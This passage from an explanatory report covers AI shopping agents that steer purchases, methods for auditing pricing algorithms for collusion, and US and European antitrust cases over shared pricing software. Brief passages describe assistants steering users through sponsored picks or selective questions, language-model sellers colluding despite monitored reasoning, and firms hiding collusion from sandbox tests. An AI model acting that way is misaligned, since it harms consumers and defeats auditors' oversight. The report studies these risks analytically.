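The labels made no statistically significant difference to people's choices. It is less clear how much the persuasion harmed them. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average, and participants in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead. Real sponsors could do more harm, because a seller with an overpriced product has more money to spend on promotion.

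A user who suspects steering can ask for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request for one cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% on average across ten open-source models. Such a request probably helps less if the agent never learned what the user cares about. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a synthetic test to examine how a platform can steer a purchase through its assistant's choice of questions. An assistant designed to sell a light laptop could ask about weight and never mention battery life. Its recommendation would then follow from the user's truthful answers.

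Another defence is to use an agent that the store doesn't control, which frees users from the store's advertising but still requires them to trust the agent's maker. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its users, and a federal judge blocked the browser from doing so. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted the order, reasoning that the user is the one who accesses the store. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) reports that the case continues. It also points out that shoppers who send an agent never see the products it rejected and can't tell whether its ranking reflects quality or payment.

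### Who gains, and how to find out

Optimists argue that agents make searching and asking questions so easy that buyers end up better off. Bansal and colleagues argue that agents can uncover options that a business doesn't list and that a person wouldn't phone to ask about. If an agent finds a bicycle sale that would otherwise not have happened, it creates a gain of 40, far more than a bargaining disadvantage of 2. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. Easier comparison could also force sellers to compete harder, unless their own agents keep prices high, as language models often do in pricing experiments.

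The opposing view is that the gains will go to whoever has the better agent, or to the platform that supplies it. Zhu and colleagues expect that some consumers will rely on small models on their phones while large merchants use powerful ones in the cloud. Small losses on each deal would then add up, and users who don't notice them would have no reason to switch. Training may narrow the gap in quality. In *Loyal Agents*, a trained model with 4 billion parameters beat an earlier model twice its size on a loyalty test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026). But however well an agent is trained, the platform that supplies it will still have an interest in more expensive sales.

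Randomised experiments have shown that weaker agents get worse prices and that persuasive agents change which products get bought. None of these experiments measured how much time and effort agents save people compared with shopping for themselves, so the optimistic view is less well tested, though the gains it predicts could be larger than these harms.

A field trial could test whether agents leave shoppers better off and whether they act in shoppers' interests. Researchers would randomly assign real shoppers to buy for themselves or to use a basic agent, a strong independent agent or a platform's own agent. They would record prices, returns, time spent and how well each purchase met the shopper's needs. Afterwards, they would show shoppers what the other agents would have bought and let them swap. If users of the basic agent did better overall than people who shopped for themselves, the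 savings on search would outweigh the losses in bargaining. The researchers would also randomly vary the platform's commission while keeping products and prices the same. An agent acting in the shopper's interest should make the same recommendations whatever the commission.

The trial would also need some markets in which everyone has the strong agent, because an advantage over weaker agents disappears once everyone upgrades, while savings on search remain.

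## Can an algorithm be tested for collusion?

A competition authority that suspects two pricing programs of colluding could study their prices, read their code, examine logs of their decisions, or run them in a *sandbox*, a test environment cut off from the real market. The law determines how much access the authority has. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a trade-off between detecting collusion and keeping firms' data and algorithms confidential.

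### Prices and source code

Prices are the easiest evidence to obtain. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes comparing a market's actual prices with those that competing or colluding algorithms would set, using a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Calculating those baselines requires a good model of the market. If costs have risen without the authority noticing, competitive prices can look collusive. A price record also covers only situations that arose. If neither seller ever cut its price, the record doesn't show how the other would have responded to a cut.

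Reviewing an algorithm's code could in principle fill that gap, but Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object that this requires expensive experts, may leak trade secrets, and reveals little about how a neural network behaves. Hartline adds that the code of the pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues would show no intent to collude, because the programs learned from experience to punish rivals. Language-model sellers also write out their reasoning, but Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found that monitoring this reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

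### Sellers that never see a rival's price

An authority could also check what information a program receives. In 2018 Joseph Harrington suggested that, in a market as simple as the simulated ones, the law could prohibit algorithms that base their prices on a rival's past prices. He did not recommend this rule for real markets.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that the rule would fail even in a simulation. Two Q-learning sellers each saw only their own last price and chose from five prices. Their products were closer substitutes than in the original study. Over 100 simulations, prices ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

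When Courthoud forced one seller to cut its price for a round, the rival could not see the cut and did not react. The first seller then lowered its price further, earned less than before the cut for a few rounds, and returned to the high price. Courthoud calls this *self-punishment*. It persists because the programs rarely experiment late in training, so they almost never try the same price cut twice in a row. After a single cut, the program follows its own table to even lower prices, which earn less than the high price did, so it records the cut as a bad choice. Keeping the first cut would have been more profitable, since the rival would not have reacted. The high prices therefore pass the forced-deviation test even though they depend on a learning error.

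*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on which data the algorithms use to set prices. Restricting that data may lower prices in some markets, but an authority cannot clear a seller just because its software ignores rivals.

### Mapping a program's responses

An authority can use a sandbox to test how a program would respond to situations that never arose. Eschenbaum and Meylahn hold both sellers' strategies fixed and find which pair of prices would follow each possible pair. Drawing an arrow from each pair to the next gives a *strategy graph*.

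Two sellers choosing among three possible prices can form nine price pairs. In a simple competitive graph, all nine arrows lead straight to the pair in which both sellers charge the low price. In a typical collusive graph, almost every disturbance leads first to low prices and then back to high ones. The low-price pair is then a bottleneck, since the paths from eight of the nine pairs start there or pass through it.

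To see whether this pattern appears in learned strategies, Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in the fifteen-price market. Larger bottlenecks, longer routes back and fewer direct arrows to the final prices were each associated with a higher profit gain Δ, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. The method doesn't require knowing costs, demand or even which price is which. But correlations of this size leave more than half of the variation in Δ unexplained, so a suspicious graph would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove collusion.

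The method also misses grim trigger, because under that strategy prices never return to the high level after a cut. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method classes as competitive contain such a strategy. The method requires a complete list of the situations an algorithm can face. A Q-learner with a one-round memory and fifteen possible prices has 225, but a language model given 100 rounds of prices and sales has far too many to list.

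Hartline and colleagues raise the same objection to sandbox tests in general, and add that real inputs may differ from the simulated ones. A firm could also hide collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

### Retraining one seller

Courthoud's test retrains one seller by letting it explore again while its rival's strategy stays fixed. If the seller finds a more profitable strategy, Courthoud takes this as a sign that the two were colluding. Retrained sellers earned more, whether or not they could see the rival's prices. As a check, Courthoud also retrained a seller against a rival that always charged the competitive price, and the seller found nothing better than the competitive strategy.

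Real firms could hardly run this test, because the retrained seller would have to charge many bad prices and every rival would have to stop learning. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses only one firm's records. It calculates the best strategy from the latest profit observed for each situation and price, and the situation that followed. The new strategies were again more competitive, but the results were noisier. When sellers could see each other's prices, profits did not rise significantly.

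A gain from retraining shows only that the old strategy was not the best reply to the rival. Faulty learning can cause that as easily as collusion, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpreted a similar gain as evidence of error. The test can also miss real collusion. If two patient sellers both use win-stay, lose-shift, each is playing a best reply to the other, so retraining would find nothing better. The test is therefore best at finding high prices that a better learning algorithm would bring down anyway.

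### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that does not depend on why prices are high. It checks whether a seller responded about as well as it could to the market it faced, as measured by its swap regret (the most it could have gained by replacing each price it used with another). The audit has five steps:

1. In every round, the seller's software logs the probability it gave each price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.
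2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices, using the same correction as Exp3, which divides each quantity sold by the probability of the price charged.
3. For an assumed unit cost, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement for each price the seller used. The gains, added up and averaged over all rounds, are the estimated swap regret.
4. The auditor repeats this for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest regret, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.
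5. The auditor adds a margin for sampling error and passes the seller if the total is at most twice a target level.

The audit doesn't require the code or rivals' prices. In the paper's example, two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys whichever offers the better deal, if either is worth its price. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the sellers charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead. The table shows what seller 1 would earn per customer at different prices while seller 2 stays at 0.65.

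| Seller 1's price | Share of customers | Profit if cost is 0.10 | Profit if cost is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 48.9% | 0.1711 | 0.0978 |
| 0.50 | 43.9% | 0.1755 | 0.1097 |
| 0.55 | 38.9% | 0.1749 | 0.1166 |
| 0.60 | 33.9% | 0.1694 | 0.1186 |
| 0.65 | 28.9% | 0.1588 | 0.1155 |

At its true cost of 0.10, seller 1 would gain 0.0061 per customer by charging 0.50 instead of 0.60. This gain is its swap regret, and it is only 3.6% of the seller's profit even though its price is 20% above the competitive price. An audit must therefore measure small differences accurately.

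A test of ordinary regret would be too lenient. Suppose seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. No single price would have earned it more, because the 0.30 price brings in extra sales. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and swap regret measures that missed gain.

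### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit works only if every price on the seller's list has some chance of being chosen in every round. Software that doesn't do this can add random prices, but if each of 19 prices must come up at least 1% of the time, the software has to choose at random 19% of the time. Sellers may also have good reasons to avoid some prices. For example, they may prefer 2.99 to 3.00.

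Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement. They measure *pessimistic calibrated regret*, the highest swap regret (also called calibrated regret) consistent with the seller's records. Since raising a price does not increase sales, the auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did try. If a seller charges 2.99 but never 3.00, this assumption adds at most one cent per sale to its apparent missed profit.

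The assumption is much harsher on sellers that never try high prices. If seller 1 never charged more than 0.60, the auditor would assume that it could have kept 33.9% of customers at 0.95 and earned 0.288 per customer in the market. The seller would clearly fail the audit, so it still has to test some high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that a more lenient audit could not reliably fail sellers with lasting regret. They also show how to estimate a seller's unlogged probabilities from its prices, provided that its algorithm changes slowly.

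Both versions of the audit assess one run of the software, so a firm that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one would pass if it ran the competitive one.

### When the authority does not know costs

In the table, seller 1 has no regret if its cost is 0.25, because 0.60 is then its best price. An authority that considers that cost plausible would pass a seller whose price is well above the competitive level.

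Hartline and colleagues found that ordinary software can end up in this position without anyone lying about costs. They ran two memoryless Q-learners in this market for a million rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times. Most runs ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. In the audit, seller 1's regret was about 0.012 for its true cost of 0.10, but only 0.003 for an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, the seller fails if the authority knows its cost but passes if the authority thinks the cost could be 0.30.

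The authority therefore has to investigate costs as well as prices. Hartline and colleagues suggest that outside software suppliers could log the costs that users enter. This would help detect software that sets high prices despite correct costs, but not users who enter false costs. Two firms selling differentiated goods can both gain by overstating their costs to well-behaved agents. In the example from the meta-game section, customers pay 9% more as a result, yet each firm would pass the audit if its claimed cost seemed plausible.

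### Why the audit lets sellers use shared information

A stricter approach would stop algorithms from sharing any useful information, even through their choices in the market. In July 2026, Hartline and colleagues argued that such a ban would conflict with good learning. They study *information-value-free* equilibria, which are correlated equilibria in which no player earns more than some fixed action would have earned. A computer that knows all the payoffs can find one quickly, but they prove that players without swap regret cannot always learn one when their opponents adjust gradually, as the multiplicative weights algorithm does.

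A simplified version of the proof uses a player with three actions, whose payoffs change halfway through 1,000 rounds:

| | Rounds 1–500 | Rounds 501–1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |

A player without swap regret must choose action 1 in the first half, which earns 250. It can keep choosing action 1 for at most 250 rounds of the second half, because after that, replacing action 1 with action 3 throughout would have earned more. It must then choose action 2 for at least 250 rounds, and it finishes with a total of at least 250. No fixed action would have earned more than zero. The player did better because it used information from earlier rounds, which in the full proof comes from another learner's behaviour.

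The proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often this happens in pricing. It is a good argument against banning all implicit information exchange, but not against restricting particular data, such as competitors' confidential sales figures. The regret audit avoids the problem by letting sellers use any information, as long as they use it to respond well to the market.

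### False alarms, records and joint effects

A shopkeeper who never changes prices could fail the audit without colluding with anyone. Hartline and colleagues do not think this is a serious problem, because firms buy pricing software to increase profits and good algorithms are readily available. Their argument is less convincing for the many online sellers who use if-then repricers. A rule such as "undercut the other price by one" makes no random choices, so it could hardly produce the records needed to pass, even if its prices were low. If the audit applied to everyone, many of these sellers would have to replace their software.

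Storing the logs should be cheap. The seller would also have to prove that it drew its prices with the logged probabilities. Hartline, Long and Zhang say modern cryptography makes this possible.

Collecting enough data is much harder. For the simulation's 19 prices, a target regret of 0.003 and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 7 trillion rounds if each price has at least a 1% chance of being chosen in every round. A market with a million rounds a day would need more than 19,000 years. After only a million rounds, the margin for error would be about 8, more than eight times the highest possible price, so nobody could pass. The simulated audit left out this margin when it compared its estimates with the limit. The formula covers the worst case, and the researchers hope to reduce the amount of data required. For now, they recommend the audit mainly for online markets with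 very frequent transactions.

Auditing only one seller is also not enough. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market, the learner would pass an audit while the rival that keeps prices high would fail. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, show that bidding agents can each look competitive alone but jointly reduce what the seller receives. Auditing one agent at a time can miss this. An authority could compare several firms' records, but it would have to rule out innocent reasons for prices to move together, such as two hotels preparing for the same festival.

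## Who is liable when algorithms raise prices without an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against price-fixing, applies to a "contract, combination … or conspiracy", so customers who overpaid must show that competitors made an agreement. Even an audit that proved two sellers' prices were too high would not show that either had broken the law.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each can read the other's sign and expects its rival to match any price cut within the hour, so neither cuts. Lawyers call this *conscious parallelism*, and it is legal. A court could hardly order each station to ignore the sign across the road, but it can forbid agreements, because firms can always decline to make them.

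Direct proof of an agreement is rare, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Similar behaviour alone is not enough, because each firm may have acted independently. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, also required "plus factors". These include a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy.

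### What Section 1 reaches

| Situation | Does Section 1 apply? |
|---|---|
| Competitors agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Yes |
| Competitors use the same vendor's software | Only if there is an unlawful agreement, which courts may infer from shared private data |
| Competitors' separate programs respond to each other | No, without an agreement |
| Separate programs learn to keep prices high | No, without an agreement |

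Competitors who agree to fix prices are liable even if they use software to do it. In 2015 an online poster seller pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors and using pricing software to carry out the agreement. Competitors can't avoid liability by agreeing to use software that only recommends prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for Nevada and other western states, cited a 1960 case about car dealers who circulated a price list. The list was illegal because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point, although none of them had to charge the listed prices.

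Brown and MacKay's fast and slow retailers raise prices without contacting each other, and so do Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning sellers. European law has a similar gap. It also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of a full agreement, but these still require some contact between the firms. The hardest cases involve shared software, where competitors may never speak to each other but all deal with the same vendor.

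### Hotel prices in Atlantic City

In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests sued several casino-hotels in Atlantic City and Cendyn, the company behind their Rainmaker pricing software. According to the complaint, each hotel continuously sends Rainmaker its private data on prices and occupancy. The software analyses this together with the other hotels' data and recommends room rates several times a day. These rates load automatically into the hotel's booking system.

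Hotels can override a rate Cendyn recommends, but the guests allege that Cendyn limits overrides to "extreme circumstances", scores hotels on how often they override, and says that its clients accept 90% of its recommendations.

According to the complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more, which implies about 19% more room revenue. An ordinary hotel might accept that trade, but a casino-hotel also loses gambling income when a room stays empty, so the guests argue that a hotel acting alone would have cut its rates.

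The trial judge dismissed the case. In a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy, a vendor is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement between the customers forms the rim. The judge found no rim because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and kept the final say on prices, and the complaint did not show that Cendyn pooled their data.

On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed that decision and sent the case back. It held that the hotels' continuous reliance on the software and their simultaneous move to higher prices and lower occupancy were enough to show parallel conduct, regardless of when each hotel had signed up. The plus factors included years of financial trouble, the failure to cut rates, and the alleged exchange of private data through the software. The hotels' power to override the software did not defeat the claim, because firms can fix prices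 by agreement even if they sometimes depart from it. The court also said that the guests could not be expected to explain how proprietary software works before *discovery*, when the parties must hand over evidence.

At this stage the court had to treat the guests' allegations as true, and it did not decide whether anyone colluded or how the software actually works. It agreed with the International Center for Law & Economics that firms should not be penalised merely for using the same software, such as Excel with identical pricing formulas. In the court's view, Rainmaker differs from a shared spreadsheet because it allegedly turns competitors' private data into prices that each hotel trusts the others not to undercut.

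The court was too confident when it said it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping rates high as rooms emptied. Baek and colleagues showed that separate programs can underestimate how sensitive customers are to price if they leave rivals' prices out of their demand models. Hotels that watch each other's public rates might also avoid cutting prices because they expect rivals to do the same. The guests' complaint only had to be plausible, so these possibilities did not defeat it, but they will matter when the guests have to prove their case.

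### The same software in Las Vegas

The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result on August 15, 2025, in a case about the same vendor. Guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels first claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow Cendyn's recommendations. On appeal, they dropped this claim and argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences had together raised prices.

The court held that the licences did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. They required the hotels to pay for software and Cendyn to supply it, but did not limit how any hotel set its prices. The court compared Cendyn to a market-research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but they still have an incentive to compete.

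The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Las Vegas guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to set another's recommendations, and the court said such sharing might change its analysis. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a vendor binding control over its prices. The American Antitrust Institute asked the full court to reconsider, but the decision stood. On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

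The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims about shared software can proceed if competitors allegedly pooled sensitive private data, and will otherwise fail. This gives firms a fairly clear rule, but it doesn't cover many of the ways algorithms raise prices. In Hansen and colleagues' study, sellers reached monopoly prices without seeing each other's prices, and in Calvano and colleagues' study, sellers used only prices that a rival could look up.

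American enforcers have argued for a broader rule. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), they hold that competitors can accept an invitation to act together by hiring the same software provider, even if they never communicate directly. Under this rule, a shared algorithm can be unlawful even if it supplies only a starting price and the final prices differ.

### RealPage and its landlords

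In August 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends apartment rents. It later added landlords to the case. Ten states joined the lawsuit (Fortune, 2025). In a filing about one landlord, Willow Bridge, the Justice Department argues that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their pricing and understood that using its software would probably align it. This theory is broader than the hotel guests' claim that competitors agreed among themselves, because it rests on each landlord's dealings with RealPage. The settlements leave this theory untested at trial.

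The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed on November 24, 2025 with RealPage's consent, would impose several limits on the software:

- It could no longer use other owners' private data when recommending rents, apart from a narrow exception for properties with little data of their own.
- RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases.
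- Any cap on daily price changes would have to be the same for increases and decreases.
- RealPage could not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

The rule on price caps deals with a problem unrelated to data sharing. If software can raise a recommended rent of $2,000 by 5% in a day but lower it by only 2%, the recommendation can rise to $2,100 overnight but fall only to $1,960. Uneven caps like these would make rents fall more slowly than they rise, even if each landlord's program worked alone.

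RealPage admitted no wrongdoing in the federal settlement, and it paid no financial penalty, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M*. The judgment still appeared to be awaiting court approval in July 2026, when a related filing described its entry as a future event. RealPage argues that the settlement makes the states' own claims moot, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia's separate case has lost its trial date of March 29, 2027, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

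Landlords face duties too. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, filed on July 6, 2026, would bar the company from using software that draws on competitors' private data to recommend rents, and from agreeing with competing landlords to use a particular product. Before using another vendor's software, the company would need the vendor's certification that the product complies. It would also have to train its employees in competition law and appoint a compliance officer. On March 2, 2026, a judge gave final approval to a federal settlement with Greystar, the largest American landlord (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*).

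Renters have meanwhile won money from landlords in a nationwide class action. Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by one of the renters' law firms, says the court approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants on October 15, 2026, totaling $359,925,000. The settlements cover people who rented in properties licensed for RealPage's pricing software between October 2018 and November 2025. Those renters have until January 29, 2027 to file a claim, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

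The defendants that settled, which do not include RealPage, deny wrongdoing. The litigation continues, although the headline *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) suggests that it is over. So far, the software's users have paid far more than RealPage, even though RealPage designed it and knew how many competing landlords used it.

### New laws in California and New York

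In October 2025, the governors of both states signed laws that go further than the federal settlements. California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers every industry. It defines a *common pricing algorithm* as one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, and it also bans coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

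New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only housing. It targets software that collects rental data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. Landlords can break the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on these recommendations. Unlike the RealPage settlement, the law does not exempt public data.

Both laws make shared software riskier for vendors and users. But neither law applies if two shops each build their own program and never share a vendor or data, even though the programs could still learn to charge high prices.

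### Europe's rules on dominant firms

Under European law, a dominant firm can be liable without proof of an agreement. The European Commission's guidelines of September 2026 explain how it applies the law to *exclusionary abuses*, meaning conduct that shuts out a dominant firm's competitors, but they do not create new offences. They are of little use against two sellers that both charge high prices, because high prices usually attract competitors. European law separately prohibits unfairly high prices, but only when the firms charging them are dominant, individually or together.

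An algorithm that drives out a competitor could be a better fit for liability. In Kolumbus and Nisan's quantity-setting market, the firm with the lower cost can push its rival out by telling its agent that its cost is 0.30 when it is really 0.40. The price is then 0.65, which is still well above the firm's true cost, so a standard test for predatory pricing, which looks for prices below cost, would probably miss this.

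### Proposals for reform

The most cautious proposal is to keep requiring an agreement for liability. Firms can then use good software without worrying that a court will blame them for a competitor's choices. The Ninth Circuit warned that a looser rule could stop firms from hiring the same service providers as their competitors, which might harm competition. Den Boer and colleagues' work supports this position for slow Q-learning, which two firms would be unlikely to adopt without an explicit agreement. The argument is weaker for the simple demand models that many firms already use.

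Joseph Harrington has proposed banning certain properties of algorithms instead. In a 2018 article, he argued that the law focuses on communication because courts cannot observe the strategies in managers' heads. A program's strategy is written in its code or can be tested, so the law could prohibit the strategy itself. Harrington suggested three steps:

1. Let learning algorithms play each other in simulated markets until some reach competitive prices and others reach high ones.
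2. Identify properties that appear only when prices are high.
3. Run the simulations again with those properties banned, to check that prices fall and that the ban does not block too many useful algorithms.

A list of banned pricing practices is hard to write because sellers in different simulations reach high prices in different ways. A ban on punishing price cuts would cover the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulation but not those in Hansen and colleagues', which cannot see a rival's price cut. A ban on using rivals' prices would still allow Courthoud's sellers to charge high prices. It would also remove the data that full-information learners use to reach competitive prices quickly.

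Harrington has proposed an economic test for whether the use of third-party pricing software involves an unlawful agreement. It assumes that a vendor would design its product differently for a cartel than for customers who decide independently. In the logit market, software for a cartel would recommend 1.925 to both sellers, although either could earn more by charging 1.66 if the other stayed at 1.925. A court could ask whether a hotel acting alone would want the recommended rate. But a badly designed program could also recommend 1.925, so the answer would be evidence of an agreement but wouldn't prove one.

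Hartline and colleagues would require audits of each seller's conduct. These audits don't depend on whether sellers agreed to raise prices, but they currently need far more data than most markets produce.

The broadest proposal is to hold users responsible for what their agents do, even if the users didn't intend or understand it. Users choose the software, enter their costs, write its prompts and can switch it off. Holding only vendors liable would be a mistake, because in Kolumbus and Nisan's model two firms can raise prices by overstating their costs to well-designed agents.

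But users often can't foresee the result. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, prompts led to higher prices even though they didn't mention cooperation, and a shopkeeper could not be expected to run 300 test rounds before using one. A fairer rule would hold each party responsible for what it can control. Vendors would be liable for the software's design and their use of customers' data, and users for their inputs and for ignoring clear warnings. The Willow Bridge settlement similarly requires the vendor to certify its product and the landlord to check for the certificate.

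### When the seller who raises the price earns less

Under any rule based on conduct, a court has to identify whose conduct caused the harm. This matters less in a proven conspiracy, because each member can be liable for all of the harm. Without a conspiracy, the court would have to judge each firm separately, and the firm that raises the price may not be the one that profits most.

If only one seller is liable, it may repay too little to compensate customers or owe far more than it earned. In Bichler and colleagues' pair of language-model sellers, one kept its price at the maximum and earned about 87 a round, while the other often undercut it slightly and earned about 169. At competitive prices, each would have earned at most 13. If the law made only the first seller give up its extra profit, customers would get back about 74 a round, less than a third of the sellers' combined extra profit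 of about 230, and the second seller would keep about 156. If the first seller had to pay the full 230, it would owe more than two and a half times its own profit, mostly for money that its competitor had received.

Penalizing the second seller would be worse, because it was charging less than a rival, which competition law normally encourages. A penalty might lead it to match the higher price instead. An audit based on swap regret would also tend to flag the first seller, because it passed up the larger gain from undercutting.

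Making every seller pay in proportion to its overcharge would avoid having to decide who led the price increase. When Garra deducted such payments from language-model sellers' earnings, prices fell close to the competitive level. But a firm could then owe money for following market prices in good faith.

Orders to change the software are easier to justify than damages when the sellers made no agreement. If the first seller's agent stopped holding its price at the maximum, the second would no longer have a high price to undercut. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a similar change brought both sellers' prices down from near the maximum of 0.36 to about 0.19. Customers would pay less, and a court would not have to decide which seller owed them money for past purchases.
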